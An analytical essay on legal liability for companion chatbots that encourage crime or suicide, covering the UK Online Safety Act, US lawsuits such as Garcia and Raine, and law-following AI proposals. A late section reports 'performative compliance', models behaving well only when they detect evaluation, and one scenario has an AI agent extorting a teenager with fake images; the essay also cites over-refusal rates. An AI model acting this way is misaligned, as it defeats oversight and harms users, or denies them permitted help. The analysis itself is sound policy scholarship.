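A duty of care is a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, enforced by a regulator or by civil suit. A good reason to rely on it instead of prosecution is that a regulator that inspects all the large chatbot companies can compare their records, while a jury that tries one company has nothing to compare its record with. Supporters of this approach, including the British government, still want the criminal law to define much of the harm. For example, the offence of encouraging suicide describes something a chatbot must not do to a user. But the company is liable for poor precautions rather than for the crime, so nobody has to show that it wanted the user to die.

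Fixed rules also go out of date. Sir Jeremy Wright was the responsible minister when the government first planned the Online Safety Act. On 3 November 2026 he defended the duty of care in evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry, *The Online Safety Act* (2026). He said that a list of dos and don'ts for platforms is obsolete almost as soon as it is written. Lorna Woods, a law professor who helped devise the approach, added that companies control the design of their services and can fairly be made responsible for it. Both arguments also apply to chatbots. The companion company, unlike the boy, can change the persona, the filter and the age check.

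### Illegal content under the Online Safety Act

Under section 59 of the Act, the offences that can make content illegal are the priority offences, which include terrorism, child sexual abuse and encouraging suicide, and most other offences whose victim is an individual. Ofcom explains that content can amount to an offence because it is a crime to use the words, to possess or view the material, or to publish it. A video of a stabbing is not illegal content merely because it shows a crime. Arson is not a priority offence, so the message about the garage would be illegal content only if it amounted to one of the other offences, with the neighbour as the intended victim.

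Section 192 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 sets out how online services must judge, without a trial, whether content is illegal. A provider must treat content as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that every element of an offence is present, "including mental elements", unless it also has reasonable grounds to infer that a defence might succeed. Ofcom points out that this threshold is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and that the judgement has no criminal consequences for the user.

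Suppose the thirty-year-old woman had sent her message about the garage through a social network. A moderator who sees a fifteen-year-old describing a real neighbour and an adult telling him to do it tonight can infer that she means it, without knowing who she is. If the thread began with the two of them planning a short story, the moderator cannot infer that, and the message can stay.

Most of a provider's duties, though, concern its systems rather than single messages. The provider must assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps to reduce it, and Ofcom accepts that the provider can predict such content "on a probabilistic basis". This suits chatbots much better than an offence committed as soon as the chatbot gives one bad reply. A company would break the duty by never assessing the risk or by doing too little about it, but not just because its chatbot sent one terrible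 message in a million conversations. Ofcom could fine a company that broke the duty up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

### When nobody chose the words

Under section 59(12) of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, content generated by a bot can amount to an offence. To judge whether it does, the provider must ask what was in the mind of whoever "may be assumed to control" the bot, or of the actual controller if the provider knows who that is (section 192(7)).

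Unlike a scripted spam bot, a companion chatbot is partly controlled by the developer, the companion company, the boy himself and, on some services, another user who invented the character, but none of them chose the words about the garage.

The companion company knows that it controls the chatbot. If the Act's duties applied to it, then on the most natural reading of section 192(7) it would have to ask whether it had reasonable grounds to infer that it had itself intended the boy to start a fire. It plainly would have none, and its records would show engineers trying to prevent such replies. The low threshold would not help, because it makes up for missing evidence, and here there is plenty of evidence, all pointing to the absence of intent. The message would therefore not be illegal content for any offence that requires intent.

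The answer changes if the same chatbot runs an account on another company's social network. The network does not know who controls the account, so it assumes that a person does and infers from the words that he means them. The same sentence, sent to the same boy, would then be illegal content on the social network but lawful on the service of the company that built the chatbot. Parliament is unlikely to have intended this difference.

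A court could avoid the oddity by reading the "assumed" person as an imaginary one who means whatever the bot writes. Section 192(7) would then be the human-comparison test with the state of mind supplied, and it would suit companion chatbots. But the reference to the actual controller makes this reading difficult, and Ofcom's guidance directs providers to that person whenever they know who it is.

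The difficulty of finding a guilty mind matters much less for offences with an objective test, such as harassment. It also does not arise under a separate duty to reduce the risk of people using a service to commit or facilitate priority offences. If someone uses a chatbot to plan stalking, that person has the intent. But this duty does little for a boy whose chatbot urges him to end his life. Suicide is not a crime, so the only possible offender is whoever encouraged him, and the provider must again look for a guilty mind behind the encouragement.

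### The chatbots outside the Act

Many of these questions are still hypothetical, because the Act does not cover every chatbot. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a chatbot is not covered if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornographic content. The boy's companion meets all three conditions. Even the version that talks to him about sex probably meets them, because the pornography rules cover images, video and audio rather than text.

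The Act covers apps that let users share images, messages or other content with each other. According to *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's response to a consultation, this includes most of the chatbots that children use most. The gap is therefore smaller than some campaigners suggest, but whether a chatbot is covered has little to do with how dangerous it is, because hiding a companion chatbot's messages from other users does not make it safer.

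The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers close the gap. Section 248, in force since April, allows them to amend almost any part of the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risks of illegal AI-generated content and of AI services being used to commit or facilitate priority offences. An AI service is any internet service that can generate AI content, however little. The regulations can impose the illegal-content duties on such services and let Ofcom fine them. They can also change the Online Safety Act's provisions on bots, so ministers could fix section 192(7) without another Act.

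It would be wise for the regulations to change section 192(7). The power to make them covers only illegal content, and Stephenson Harwood gives encouragement of suicide and self-harm as an example of chatbot content that is dangerous but not illegal. Such encouragement is a crime when a person intends it. The firm's description is right only if a chatbot's words have no author with the necessary intent. In that case, regulations that left section 192(7) unchanged could bring every chatbot within the Act and still not cover messages that encourage suicide or self-harm.

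The House of Lords agreed to the power to make regulations by 83 votes to 64 on 18 March 2026, the day it first backed Baroness Kidron's chatbot offences. Lord Hanson, for the government, asked for "breathing space" to consult and reminded peers that they could reject the regulations. In the April debate, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, he argued that using regulations keeps a single coherent system and strengthens Parliament's scrutiny of it. But Lord Russell of Liverpool, who had served on the committee that examines secondary legislation, called the quality of much such legislation "lamentable". Lauro Fava of the law firm Pinsent Masons expects chatbots would need tailored rules, which would complicate an Act he already finds too prescriptive.

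By early December 2026 there were no regulations under the new power, and neither a draft nor the promised progress report had appeared. On 16 November, in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026), the online safety minister, Ian Murray, still described the Act's duties as duties on user-to-user and search services. Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), published on 24 November, introduces a discussion paper on AI companions and makes no rules.

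The government has also promised measures that go beyond illegal content. It will bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content, stop other chatbots from offering them sexual role-play, and require regular breaks in their conversations. The first children's regulations, due by the end of 2026, cover social media, and the definitions for chatbots will come later. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that Australia's lower house has amended a duty-of-care bill to protect children from chatbots that simulate intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships. The rules on breaks and dependence, like parts of Kidron's draft, do not need the human-comparison test, because they cover conduct that is lawful between people.

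### Kidron's reply on enforcement and redress

Kidron thinks ministers are adding duties to a system that does not enforce its existing ones. In March she told the Lords that civil enforcement of the Act had produced "one fine of £55,000" (Parallel Parliament). That was an undercount, since Ofcom had fined the pornography company AVS Group £1 million in December 2025. Still, the early fines fell mostly on pornography sites and fringe services rather than on the products most children use.

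In April she added that the planned regulations "do not extend to enforcement or to redress". The claim about enforcement is too strong, because the new power explicitly allows regulations to give Ofcom its enforcement functions, including fines. Her better argument is about how Ofcom uses the powers it has. According to the chair of the Communications and Digital Committee, a recent Ofcom report found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties took effect. Wright replied that harms keep multiplying, so a lack of change is not necessarily a failure, but he also thought that the Act allows more than Ofcom is prepared to do. Damian Collins, who chaired the committee on the draft bill, said that Ofcom wrongly denies that platforms have a duty to look for illegal content. The codes that Murray announced a fortnight later do recommend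 proactive detection of some material, including new child abuse images. But since people who helped shape the Act think Ofcom is too cautious, making it responsible for every chatbot as well is not an obvious improvement.

Kidron is right about redress. Ofcom uses individual complaints only to assess whether services are doing enough, as Woodhouse (2026) explains in *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing. If the boy's parents report the chatbot, their complaint may one day contribute to an investigation, but they get no remedy themselves.

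Regulation can keep prosecution in reserve, which meets part of her complaint. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) describes a new offence of failing to comply with an Ofcom decision about intimate images. A company can commit this offence only after Ofcom has told it exactly what to do, which leaves little room to argue that the law is vague or to dispute what a chatbot intended. Parliament could create the same offence for chatbots, which would be far easier to prove than incitement.

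### Negligence and defective products

The United States has no equivalent of Ofcom, and bereaved families there have sued. A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and harm caused by that failure. Product liability concerns the product itself, and in many states a manufacturer is liable for a defective design or an inadequate warning even if nobody intended the danger or knew of it.

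In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the companion app Character.AI, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*). Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, aged 14, after months of romantic and sexual conversation with characters on the app. His last exchange with the character he was most attached to included a message asking him to come home to it.

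A criminal court would have struggled with that message, because a person who wrote it might or might not have meant to encourage suicide. Garcia's design claims did not depend on that intent. She alleged that the company had made its characters seem human, had not confirmed users' ages and had given them no way to exclude indecent content. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Conway held that the defendants owed a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk. She also held that the app was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

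That line will be hard to draw when a chatbot's main fault is what it writes. A missing age check is clearly a design fault. A tendency to agree with angry teenagers is also a design fault if training produced it, but a jury can see that tendency only in the chatbot's conversations.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025. Their son Adam, who was 16, had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later talked to it at length about suicide before he died that April. According to the complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations. The Raines also allege that OpenAI cut months of safety testing to a week to launch the model ahead of a rival. A jury could accept all of that without finding that anyone at OpenAI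 wished Adam harm. The parents later also alleged intentional misconduct, saying that OpenAI had loosened its rules on self-harm conversations before his death.

OpenAI denied liability in its answer of November 2025. It said that Adam had broken its terms of use, that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times. These arguments are mostly about causation and would matter just as much in a manslaughter trial, but in their civil case the Raines need to win them only on the balance of probabilities.

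### Criminal statutes in civil claims

A claimant can also use the criminal law directly. Under the American doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety statute can itself count as a failure to take reasonable care. The classic case is *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), in which a man driving a buggy at night without the lights that the law required died in a collision with a car. New York's highest court held that his unexcused failure to carry lights was negligence in itself, so the jury had no business deciding whether a careful driver might have done without them. The claimant generally has to show that:

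1. the defendant broke the statute without an excuse
2. the statute exists to prevent this kind of harm
3. the victim belongs to the group it protects
4. the breach caused the harm

Garcia relied on a Florida statute that makes it a crime to knowingly use an online service to solicit or entice a child into unlawful sexual conduct. The second and third conditions are easy to argue, since the statute protects children from sexual exploitation. The first is much harder, because the claimant borrows the whole offence, including the requirement that somebody acted "knowingly". Garcia therefore alleged that the defendants had knowingly designed a sexualised product that would behave this way with children. The judge let the claim proceed, but the court would have had to decide at trial whether knowledge about the design, rather than about a particular conversation, is enough, and whether sexual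 role-play in text with a machine is unlawful sexual conduct at all.

Negligence per se lowers the standard of proof but still requires proving intent, which an ordinary negligence claim does not. The ordinary claim will therefore be safer for most families. The criminal statute is more useful for persuading a jury that the conduct was serious.

The Raines used criminal law differently, through California's Unfair Competition Law. It allows people to sue over any "unlawful" business practice, including a breach of a criminal statute that gives victims no right to sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the state's highest court let a private company sue shops under this law for selling cigarettes to children, which is an offence under the Penal Code. The Raines' complaint cites section 401, the felony of encouraging suicide, and the rules against practising psychology without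 a licence. Section 401 also requires a mental element. Remedies under the Unfair Competition Law are limited to restitution and injunctions, so damages for Adam's death would have to come from the other claims. But an injunction may matter most to other families. The Raines asked for measures close to what a regulator would order: age verification, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about self-harm, and an independent monitor to check compliance.

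### Settlements and Florida's request for an injunction

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* before trial, along with suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms. Character.AI had already stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025, a change Kidron attributes to Sewell's death. The families may well have got what they most wanted, but everyone else got only a ruling on the pleadings from one federal trial judge, and no jury decided whether the evidence supported the claims. OpenAI was not part of those settlements.

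A state can sue without waiting for a family to come forward, and it has less reason to settle quietly. Uthmeier filed Florida's civil suit against OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 and asked for an injunction in late September. Rohrer describes the request as a new filing in the original case that seeks to prevent OpenAI development. Unlike a fine, an injunction can come before any verdict and can change a product. But judges usually fit an injunction to the harm in front of them, and halting work on future models would not by itself change how the present ChatGPT answers a man who is planning a shooting. To decide which development is safe enough to continue, the court would need the kind of technical staff that a regulator employs.

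### American proposals for statutory duties

Legislators can give claimants a clearer duty to rely on, as California has done for companion chatbots. Since 1 January 2026, operators of these chatbots have had to maintain a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide, remind users they know to be minors to take breaks, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material for those users. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Kidron could not get this redress in Britain. A second Californian law, in force since the same day, bars defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

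Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let individuals and attorneys general sue developers for defective design or failure to warn. Claimants would no longer have to rely on each judge to distinguish between an app and its ideas as Conway did.

The more ambitious SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it was still a discussion draft on 4 December, with one Republican backer. The liability rule would reverse the usual position, in which the absence of intent is the developer's best defence. It would fit an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer, because the agent itself does the damage and the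 stranger never agreed to deal with it. It fits the garage case less well, because the boy burned the building, and a court would have to decide whether the chatbot's message to him was an action against the neighbour, who is a third party. If the chatbot had urged the boy to end his own life, the victim would be the user, not a third party, and his parents would probably have to rely on negligence or product liability.

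## The case for building models to obey the criminal law

Whatever regulators or courts require, someone at the companion company still has to decide how the model should answer the boy. Law-following AI is a proposal about that decision. Its supporters want AI agents to refuse illegal instructions and to refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The ban on illegal means matters more in the garage case, because nobody told the chatbot to encourage arson. The company told it to play a devoted friend, which is lawful, but the message it sent was an unlawful way of doing that.

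*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. It contrasts a law-following agent with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its user and breaks the law whenever doing so benefits the user. A henchman may obey the law most of the time, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, because a crime that is discovered could get its user into trouble. It has no reason to obey when discovery is unlikely.

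In one of their scenarios, set in 2028, criminals tell an agent to find people in an online chat group who have just made money from cryptocurrency, and to extort them. The agent identifies a 16-year-old boy from an old email address, makes fake pornographic images of him, and threatens to send them to his family and classmates. He pays $90,000. People already commit this crime, but they need time and skill, and often accomplices who might refuse or go to the police. An agent that refused would hinder the criminals just as an accomplice's refusal would.

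### The argument from agency law

Agency law governs people who act for others, such as employees and brokers. An agent owes loyalty and obedience to the principal, the person they act for, but has to follow only lawful instructions. A promise to do something illegal is unenforceable, and an agent who commits a wrong on the principal's orders is personally liable for it. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that these rules assume an agent with an independent duty to obey the law. If a company that sells online companionship employs a woman to write its messages, she can refuse to tell a boy to start a fire, and the risk of prison gives her a good reason to. Software has no such duty and can't go to prison. If the company replaces her with a chatbot, it gets equal obedience without a restraint that lawmakers took for granted.

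This shows a gap, but not that design is the best way to fill it. Diamantis proposes that courts instead hold the company liable for the chatbot as they would for an employee. O'Keefe and colleagues want liability as well but doubt it is enough, because a capable agent's crimes may be hard to detect, causation may be hard to prove, and the company may have too little money to pay. They add that the law already builds obedience into other artificial actors, since states charter companies only for lawful purposes and can dissolve those that keep breaking the law. Similarly, soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders.

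O'Keefe and colleagues think the case is strongest for agents that exercise government power, where liability is weakest. Suppose the warden of a US state prison deceives medical staff so that a prisoner goes without treatment. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner has no claim against the agent, which is not a person, the state, which is immune, or the staff, who acted in good faith. For private companies, O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure when the law should require law-following design, and systems that only produce text are not their main concern. Applying their argument to a companion chatbot therefore stretches it, though the same gap in agency law exists there.

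Developers could instead train models to follow ethical principles, and to a large extent they do. O'Keefe and colleagues object that these are the principles of a few companies. They cite Google's image generator, which in early 2024 depicted German soldiers from 1943 as racially diverse and refused to draw a white couple. Critics concluded that Google's staff were imposing their politics. By contrast, elected legislatures make the laws in a democracy, and courts settle disputes about what they mean. Supporters still do not want models to follow only the law. Kolt and colleagues use the wider term "legal alignment" for designing AI systems around legal rules, methods and concepts, and they call this approach a "critical lower bound".

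When O'Keefe first proposed law-following AI online, in the 2022 post *Law-Following AI 1*, a reader objected that it was redundant. The reader argued that a model that follows human preferences will already obey any law that is obviously good in all circumstances, and that the remaining laws may be too few or too trivial to matter. But this depends on whose preferences the model follows. A chatbot trained to please its users has learned nothing about what their neighbours want, and the law against arson exists largely to protect neighbours.

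### Avoiding the conduct, whatever the state of mind

Many crimes require intent, and lawyers disagree about whether a model can have any. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a way round the problem. Under the Model Penal Code, making a false or misleading written statement to obtain property is an offence, and a jury must find a guilty state of mind to convict someone of it. But a developer can build an agent that never makes false statements when trying to obtain someone's property, without deciding whether the agent has a mind. The agent avoids the prohibited conduct, so its state of mind doesn't matter. O'Keefe and colleagues would mark the AI version of the offence with an asterisk to avoid confusing it with the human crime.

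A jury considers intent when judging what someone has already done, because it would be unjust to condemn a person who meant no harm. A designer can set intent aside when deciding what a model should refuse to do, because the aim is to prevent harm and nobody is punished when a model declines to send a message.

The variant works well for grooming, where the criminal law fits chatbots worst. It drops the English offence's requirements about the sender's age and sexual motive, which leaves a rule against sending sexual messages to a child under 16. A developer can train a model to follow that rule and test whether it does.

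For incitement, ignoring the state of mind would rule out too much. A character in a short story can say "do it tonight", the same words the chatbot sent to the boy, and a model that avoided those words everywhere could not help write a crime novel. Some crimes depend almost entirely on the mental element. A courier who knowingly delivers a stolen painting does the same things as one who doesn't know it is stolen.

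A fuller version of the proposal covers most of these cases. An agent would breach the AI version of an offence if it did the prohibited act when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. This standard is close to negligence, and it specifies the state of mind required, which the human-comparison test does not. A reasonable person who had read the boy's messages for weeks would have expected a fire, but one helping a novelist would not. The standard is stricter than the law of solicitation, which requires intent.

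### What the developers have written

The leading developers' specifications refer to the law, but none simply orders the model to obey it. OpenAI's Model Spec of 12 February 2025, quoted by O'Keefe and colleagues, included a rule to "comply with applicable laws", which covered both illegal content and illegal actions, and stated that models "must not engage in illegal activity". *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) presented the same version as a commitment to customisation and intellectual freedom, with guardrails against real harm. The Spec also banned sexual content involving minors and the encouragement of self-harm, whether or not local law did. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under 18 that rule out even non-explicit romantic role-play with teenagers.

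OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a chain of command that includes the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, businesses that build on its models, and users. OpenAI does not want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own. The Spec's stated aims are to empower users and developers, prevent serious harm, and maintain OpenAI's "license to operate". A model that broke the law would threaten that license even if it hurt nobody.

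Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude included a principle that the model should prefer the answer "least associated with planning or engaging in any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". Anthropic now relies less on rules. In the constitution of 21 January 2026, it relies mainly on the model's values and judgement, and treats the rule of law as one consideration among many. It keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on producing child sexual abuse material. Claude should also direct users to emergency help when a life is at risk, whatever the deploying company's instructions. Anthropic wants Claude's conscience to restrain it where the law would permit something terrible, so this is not law-following AI in the strict sense.

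A backstop of this kind is needed because, after *Melchert-Dinkel*, a chatbot that obeyed only Minnesota's criminal law could urge someone to end their life, as long as it gave no practical help. OpenAI's rule on self-harm and Anthropic's reliance on judgement both exclude such a message, for reasons that do not depend on state law.

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on a Meta document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which set out what staff should treat as acceptable chatbot behaviour. Under the standards, a chatbot could engage a child in "conversations that are romantic or sensual" but could not describe sexual actions to a child during role-play. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages mistaken and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

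The attorneys general who wrote to the AI companies that month thought such conduct appeared to be criminal, but this is doubtful for much of it. An adult who tells a child that he adores her, and goes no further, may not have committed either the English offence of sexual communication with a child or the US federal offence of enticement. Meta had drawn its line between romance and sex, roughly where the criminal law draws it, and the result was indefensible. To stop chatbots from courting children, a developer needs a rule stricter than the criminal law, like the one OpenAI adopted for teenagers.

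### How a written rule reaches a reply

Suppose the companion company's specification forbids encouraging crime. Graders apply the rule when they score the model's replies during training. Some models also look up the relevant part of the specification and reason about it before they answer, as Kolt and colleagues describe. Before release, testers run a set of prompts and count the replies that break the rule.

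The rule can fail at any of these steps. Meta's rule failed at the writing step. Graders who see one exchange at a time may miss what the boy has revealed over several weeks. They may also reward warmth and agreement, which conflicts with the rule because the most agreeable reply to a boy who wants revenge is to encourage him. Test prompts also tend to be shorter and more explicit than real conversations.

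Making a model more cautious also makes it refuse more requests that it should allow. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025. Depending on the test, it correctly refused between 85 and 99 per cent of forbidden requests and wrongly refused between 15 and 29 per cent of permitted ones. Newer models may do better, but developers still have to balance the two kinds of error. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, suggests that a model could respond to an illegal request by calming the user down. This would suit the boy better than a bare refusal, which might end the conversation while he was just as angry and still had the matches.

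A more serious worry is that a model could learn to obey only when someone is testing it. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this "performative compliance" and cites experiments in which models recognised that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour. Graders can score only the behaviour they see, so they give the same marks to a model that always obeys and one that obeys only when observed. The problem is just as bad for developers who train models on ethical principles. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that current training methods give no strong guarantee that a model will obey any set of rules, so developers who choose the law as their standard still lack a reliable way to make models follow it.

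### How the law could require it

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch several rules that a legislature could impose on people who develop, possess, deploy or use AI agents. A developer might have to take reasonable care to make an agent law-following, while a company that deploys a lawless agent might be liable even if it took care. Knowingly possessing or using a lawless agent could also be a violation. Courts could award punitive damages against reckless developers, and regulators could impose civil penalties for an agent's illegal act even if the act harmed nobody.

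For high-stakes uses, starting with government, O'Keefe and colleagues would rather act before deployment by requiring an agent to reach a minimum score on a test of legal compliance. Private developers might only have to disclose which laws their agents are instructed to follow and how reliably they do so. Other proposals would deprive lawless agents of the benefits of their conduct. People could cancel contracts that an agent had tricked them into, and government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacked a certificate. The most drastic idea is to design chips that run only certified agents. Whoever issued the certificates would then control much of the software anyone could use. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves worry that strict limits on private ownership would threaten innovation and personal liberty.

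The European Union has considered a milder requirement. A 2024 draft of its code of practice for general-purpose AI called for developers of the riskiest models to consider a tendency to "lawlessness", defined as acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties of "similarly situated persons". This applies the human-comparison test as part of a risk assessment.

A minimum score is useful only if the test measures whether models obey the law. The best-known legal benchmark, LegalBench, instead tests whether a model can spot a legal issue, recall the rule and apply it. In the original 2023 results, GPT-4 applied rules correctly 82.2 per cent of the time, but models recalled them correctly only 59.2 per cent of the time. By late 2025, GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points above GPT-3.5, according to Lawfare. But a model can know the law perfectly and still break it. Hernandez Delgado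 has proposed a benchmark for compliance itself, which would also check whether a model's behaviour changes with the circumstances. Any such test would need versions for different countries, since a good score on Californian law is little evidence of compliance with English law.

### One message, two countries

Suppose a man in Minnesota asks his AI agent to write to a woman in England who he knows is suicidal, urging her to end her life but giving no practical information. The agent's developer is in California. Kolt and colleagues list several places whose law might govern, including those of the developer, the user and the person affected, and what the agent does depends on which law it follows.

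| Law the agent follows | Would a person commit a crime by sending the message? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The user's (Minnesota) | Not under the suicide statute, since the state cannot punish encouragement alone | Sends it |
| The developer's (California) | Probably, if the message counts as active participation and the statute survives a free-speech challenge | Refuses |
| The recipient's (England) | Yes, if he intends to encourage her and English law reaches someone acting from abroad | Refuses |
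| The strictest of the three | Yes, subject to the same doubts | Refuses |

The user's law gives an appalling answer here, but the recipient's law and the strictest law can also give wrong answers. Suppose a charity in London asks the same agent to email safety advice to young gay men in Uganda. This is lawful in England, but Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act 2023 punishes the promotion of homosexuality with up to 20 years in prison, and a court there might well apply it to the charity's emails. An agent that followed the recipient's law or the strictest law would refuse to send them, while one that followed the user's law would agree. None of the three rules gives the right answer for both the woman in England and the men in Uganda.

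The two cases differ in whether the message hurts the person who receives it, and no rule about jurisdiction takes that into account. A developer could instead choose a core of offences that nearly every country recognises, such as murder and fraud, and apply it everywhere. O'Keefe has always proposed obedience to a defined set of laws rather than to all of them, but someone has to define the set. If the developer does, a private company is again deciding which values count, which is the problem law-following AI was supposed to solve. If each legislature does, the Ugandan parliament can include its own Act in the set.

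In practice, a model also has to infer where people are from account details and location data, which may be wrong. Kolt and colleagues suggest giving models an up-to-date database of local law and testing how well they identify the right jurisdiction. They leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should have the final say.

### Bad laws, vague laws and missing facts

Supporters have a partial answer to the problem of bad laws. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about foundational rules, such as the core of criminal and constitutional law, and they accept that legal systems need some disobedience to develop. An agent that refuses to help break an unjust law also leaves people free to break it themselves. But that freedom matters less if agents come to do most office work and a small charity can no longer manage without them.

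Perfect obedience would cause trouble even with good laws. According to Lawfare, people resent full enforcement of rules they support, as drivers do when cameras catch every offence. Legislators often write broad rules and expect officials to enforce them selectively. An agent that never broke these rules would follow them more strictly than the legislators intended, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues would sometimes let an agent take a legal risk.

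Vagueness is less of a problem for the core crimes than for the rest of the law. The message about the garage, for example, is a clear case. For harder questions, an agent could predict what a court would decide, as a lawyer does when advising a client. O'Keefe and colleagues add that the agent must not base its prediction on bribing a judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon. Some evidence suggests that models can also apply vague standards such as reasonableness. In a study described in Lawfare, language models, like human jurors, judged carelessness more by how common a precaution is than by its cost. That is encouraging if the aim is to match ordinary people, but most legal scholars think this way of judging carelessness is mistaken.

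A chatbot usually cannot check the facts. The boy may say he is nineteen, and the neighbour may not exist. People also act on incomplete information, and the law often judges them on what they believed or should have realised, but a person with doubts can telephone someone or go and look. A chatbot can ask questions and notice that the user has mentioned his homework, but a determined liar will get past it. Suspicion can also lead a chatbot to treat people unfairly. Lawfare warns that a model might learn that men commit more violent crime than women, and so refuse a man's request when it would have granted the same request from a woman.

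Hernandez Delgado argues that a model trained to avoid encouraging crime may learn to follow the letter of the law but not its spirit, avoiding only the obvious words. It could stop telling the boy to burn the garage and instead praise his courage and remind him that the neighbour is away tonight. To prevent this, developers must train the model to respect the law's purpose, and working out that purpose requires moral and social judgement. On this view, training a model to follow the law becomes the ethical training it was meant to replace.

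This is right that judgement is needed, but it overstates how much. Judges routinely consider the purpose of statutes without claiming a general licence to do good. Kolt and colleagues suggest borrowing judges' methods, such as rules about which sources an interpreter may consult. The purpose of the law against inciting arson is not hard to find, and a model that respected it would have much less discretion than one told simply to be ethical.

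### Laws written for people

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, describes a start-up whose founder hands the work to a team of agents. One collects data from websites, another searches patents for product ideas, and a third writes glowing forecasts for investors. Each may be breaking a law, and no human is watching. Kolt expects serious obstacles to aligning far more capable agents with existing law, because lawmakers did not have such agents in mind.

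Many laws work tolerably well only because people are slow and few. One resident who objects to every planning application in town is a nuisance, but an agent that objects to every application in the country could halt the planning system without breaking any rule. A criminal could also divide a crime among many agents so that each is given only a harmless part and none has enough information to be an accomplice. Knowledge can be divided among a company's employees in the same way, but a court can at least ask the company's managers what they should have noticed.

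O'Keefe and colleagues agree that legislatures will need new laws for AI agents. Their reasonable-person standard becomes more demanding as agents improve, because it considers what the agent knows and can work out. Another proposal, which Lawfare reports, looks at results instead and would count an AI system as unreasonable if it caused injury more often than the combined rate for all the people and AI systems doing the same thing. Applying this test to a companion chatbot would require knowing how often human friends encourage a teenager to commit a crime, and nobody has that figure.

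Large numbers of obedient agents would also make legal mistakes more harmful. When a judge misreads a statute today, the error spreads slowly and many people ignore it. If every agent followed the ruling, one judge could change the behaviour of millions of them overnight. Anyone who wanted to control the agents would then have a strong reason to pressure that judge. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes about the law that governs agents to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

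## The case against the human comparison

Prosecutors, legislators and the designers of law-following AI disagree about much, but most of them start by imagining that a person had produced the chatbot's words. Their opponents reject this starting point. The free-speech lawyers among them would rather compare a chatbot to a book. Others would compare it to a car with faulty brakes, or worry that lonely people will lose their only source of support if companies become afraid. Some of these arguments conflict.

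### Free speech

The US Supreme Court set the modern rule on incitement in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. The First Amendment would probably not protect a person who sent the boy the message about the garage and meant it, but it probably would if she had said only that people like the neighbour deserve to lose their garages.

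The rule on threats comes from *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, and Colorado convicted him because a reasonable person would have found them threatening. The Supreme Court held that the state also had to prove he was at least reckless about whether his messages would come across as threats of violence. The Court added that incitement requires more, presumably purpose or knowledge, because it is so close to political advocacy.

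A legislature cannot drop the requirement of a guilty mind when it punishes incitement. The GUARD Act requires knowledge or reckless disregard, but even that might be too low a standard where the charge is that a chatbot urged a minor to violence. The bill's supporters would answer that it punishes releasing a product to children, which is not advocacy.

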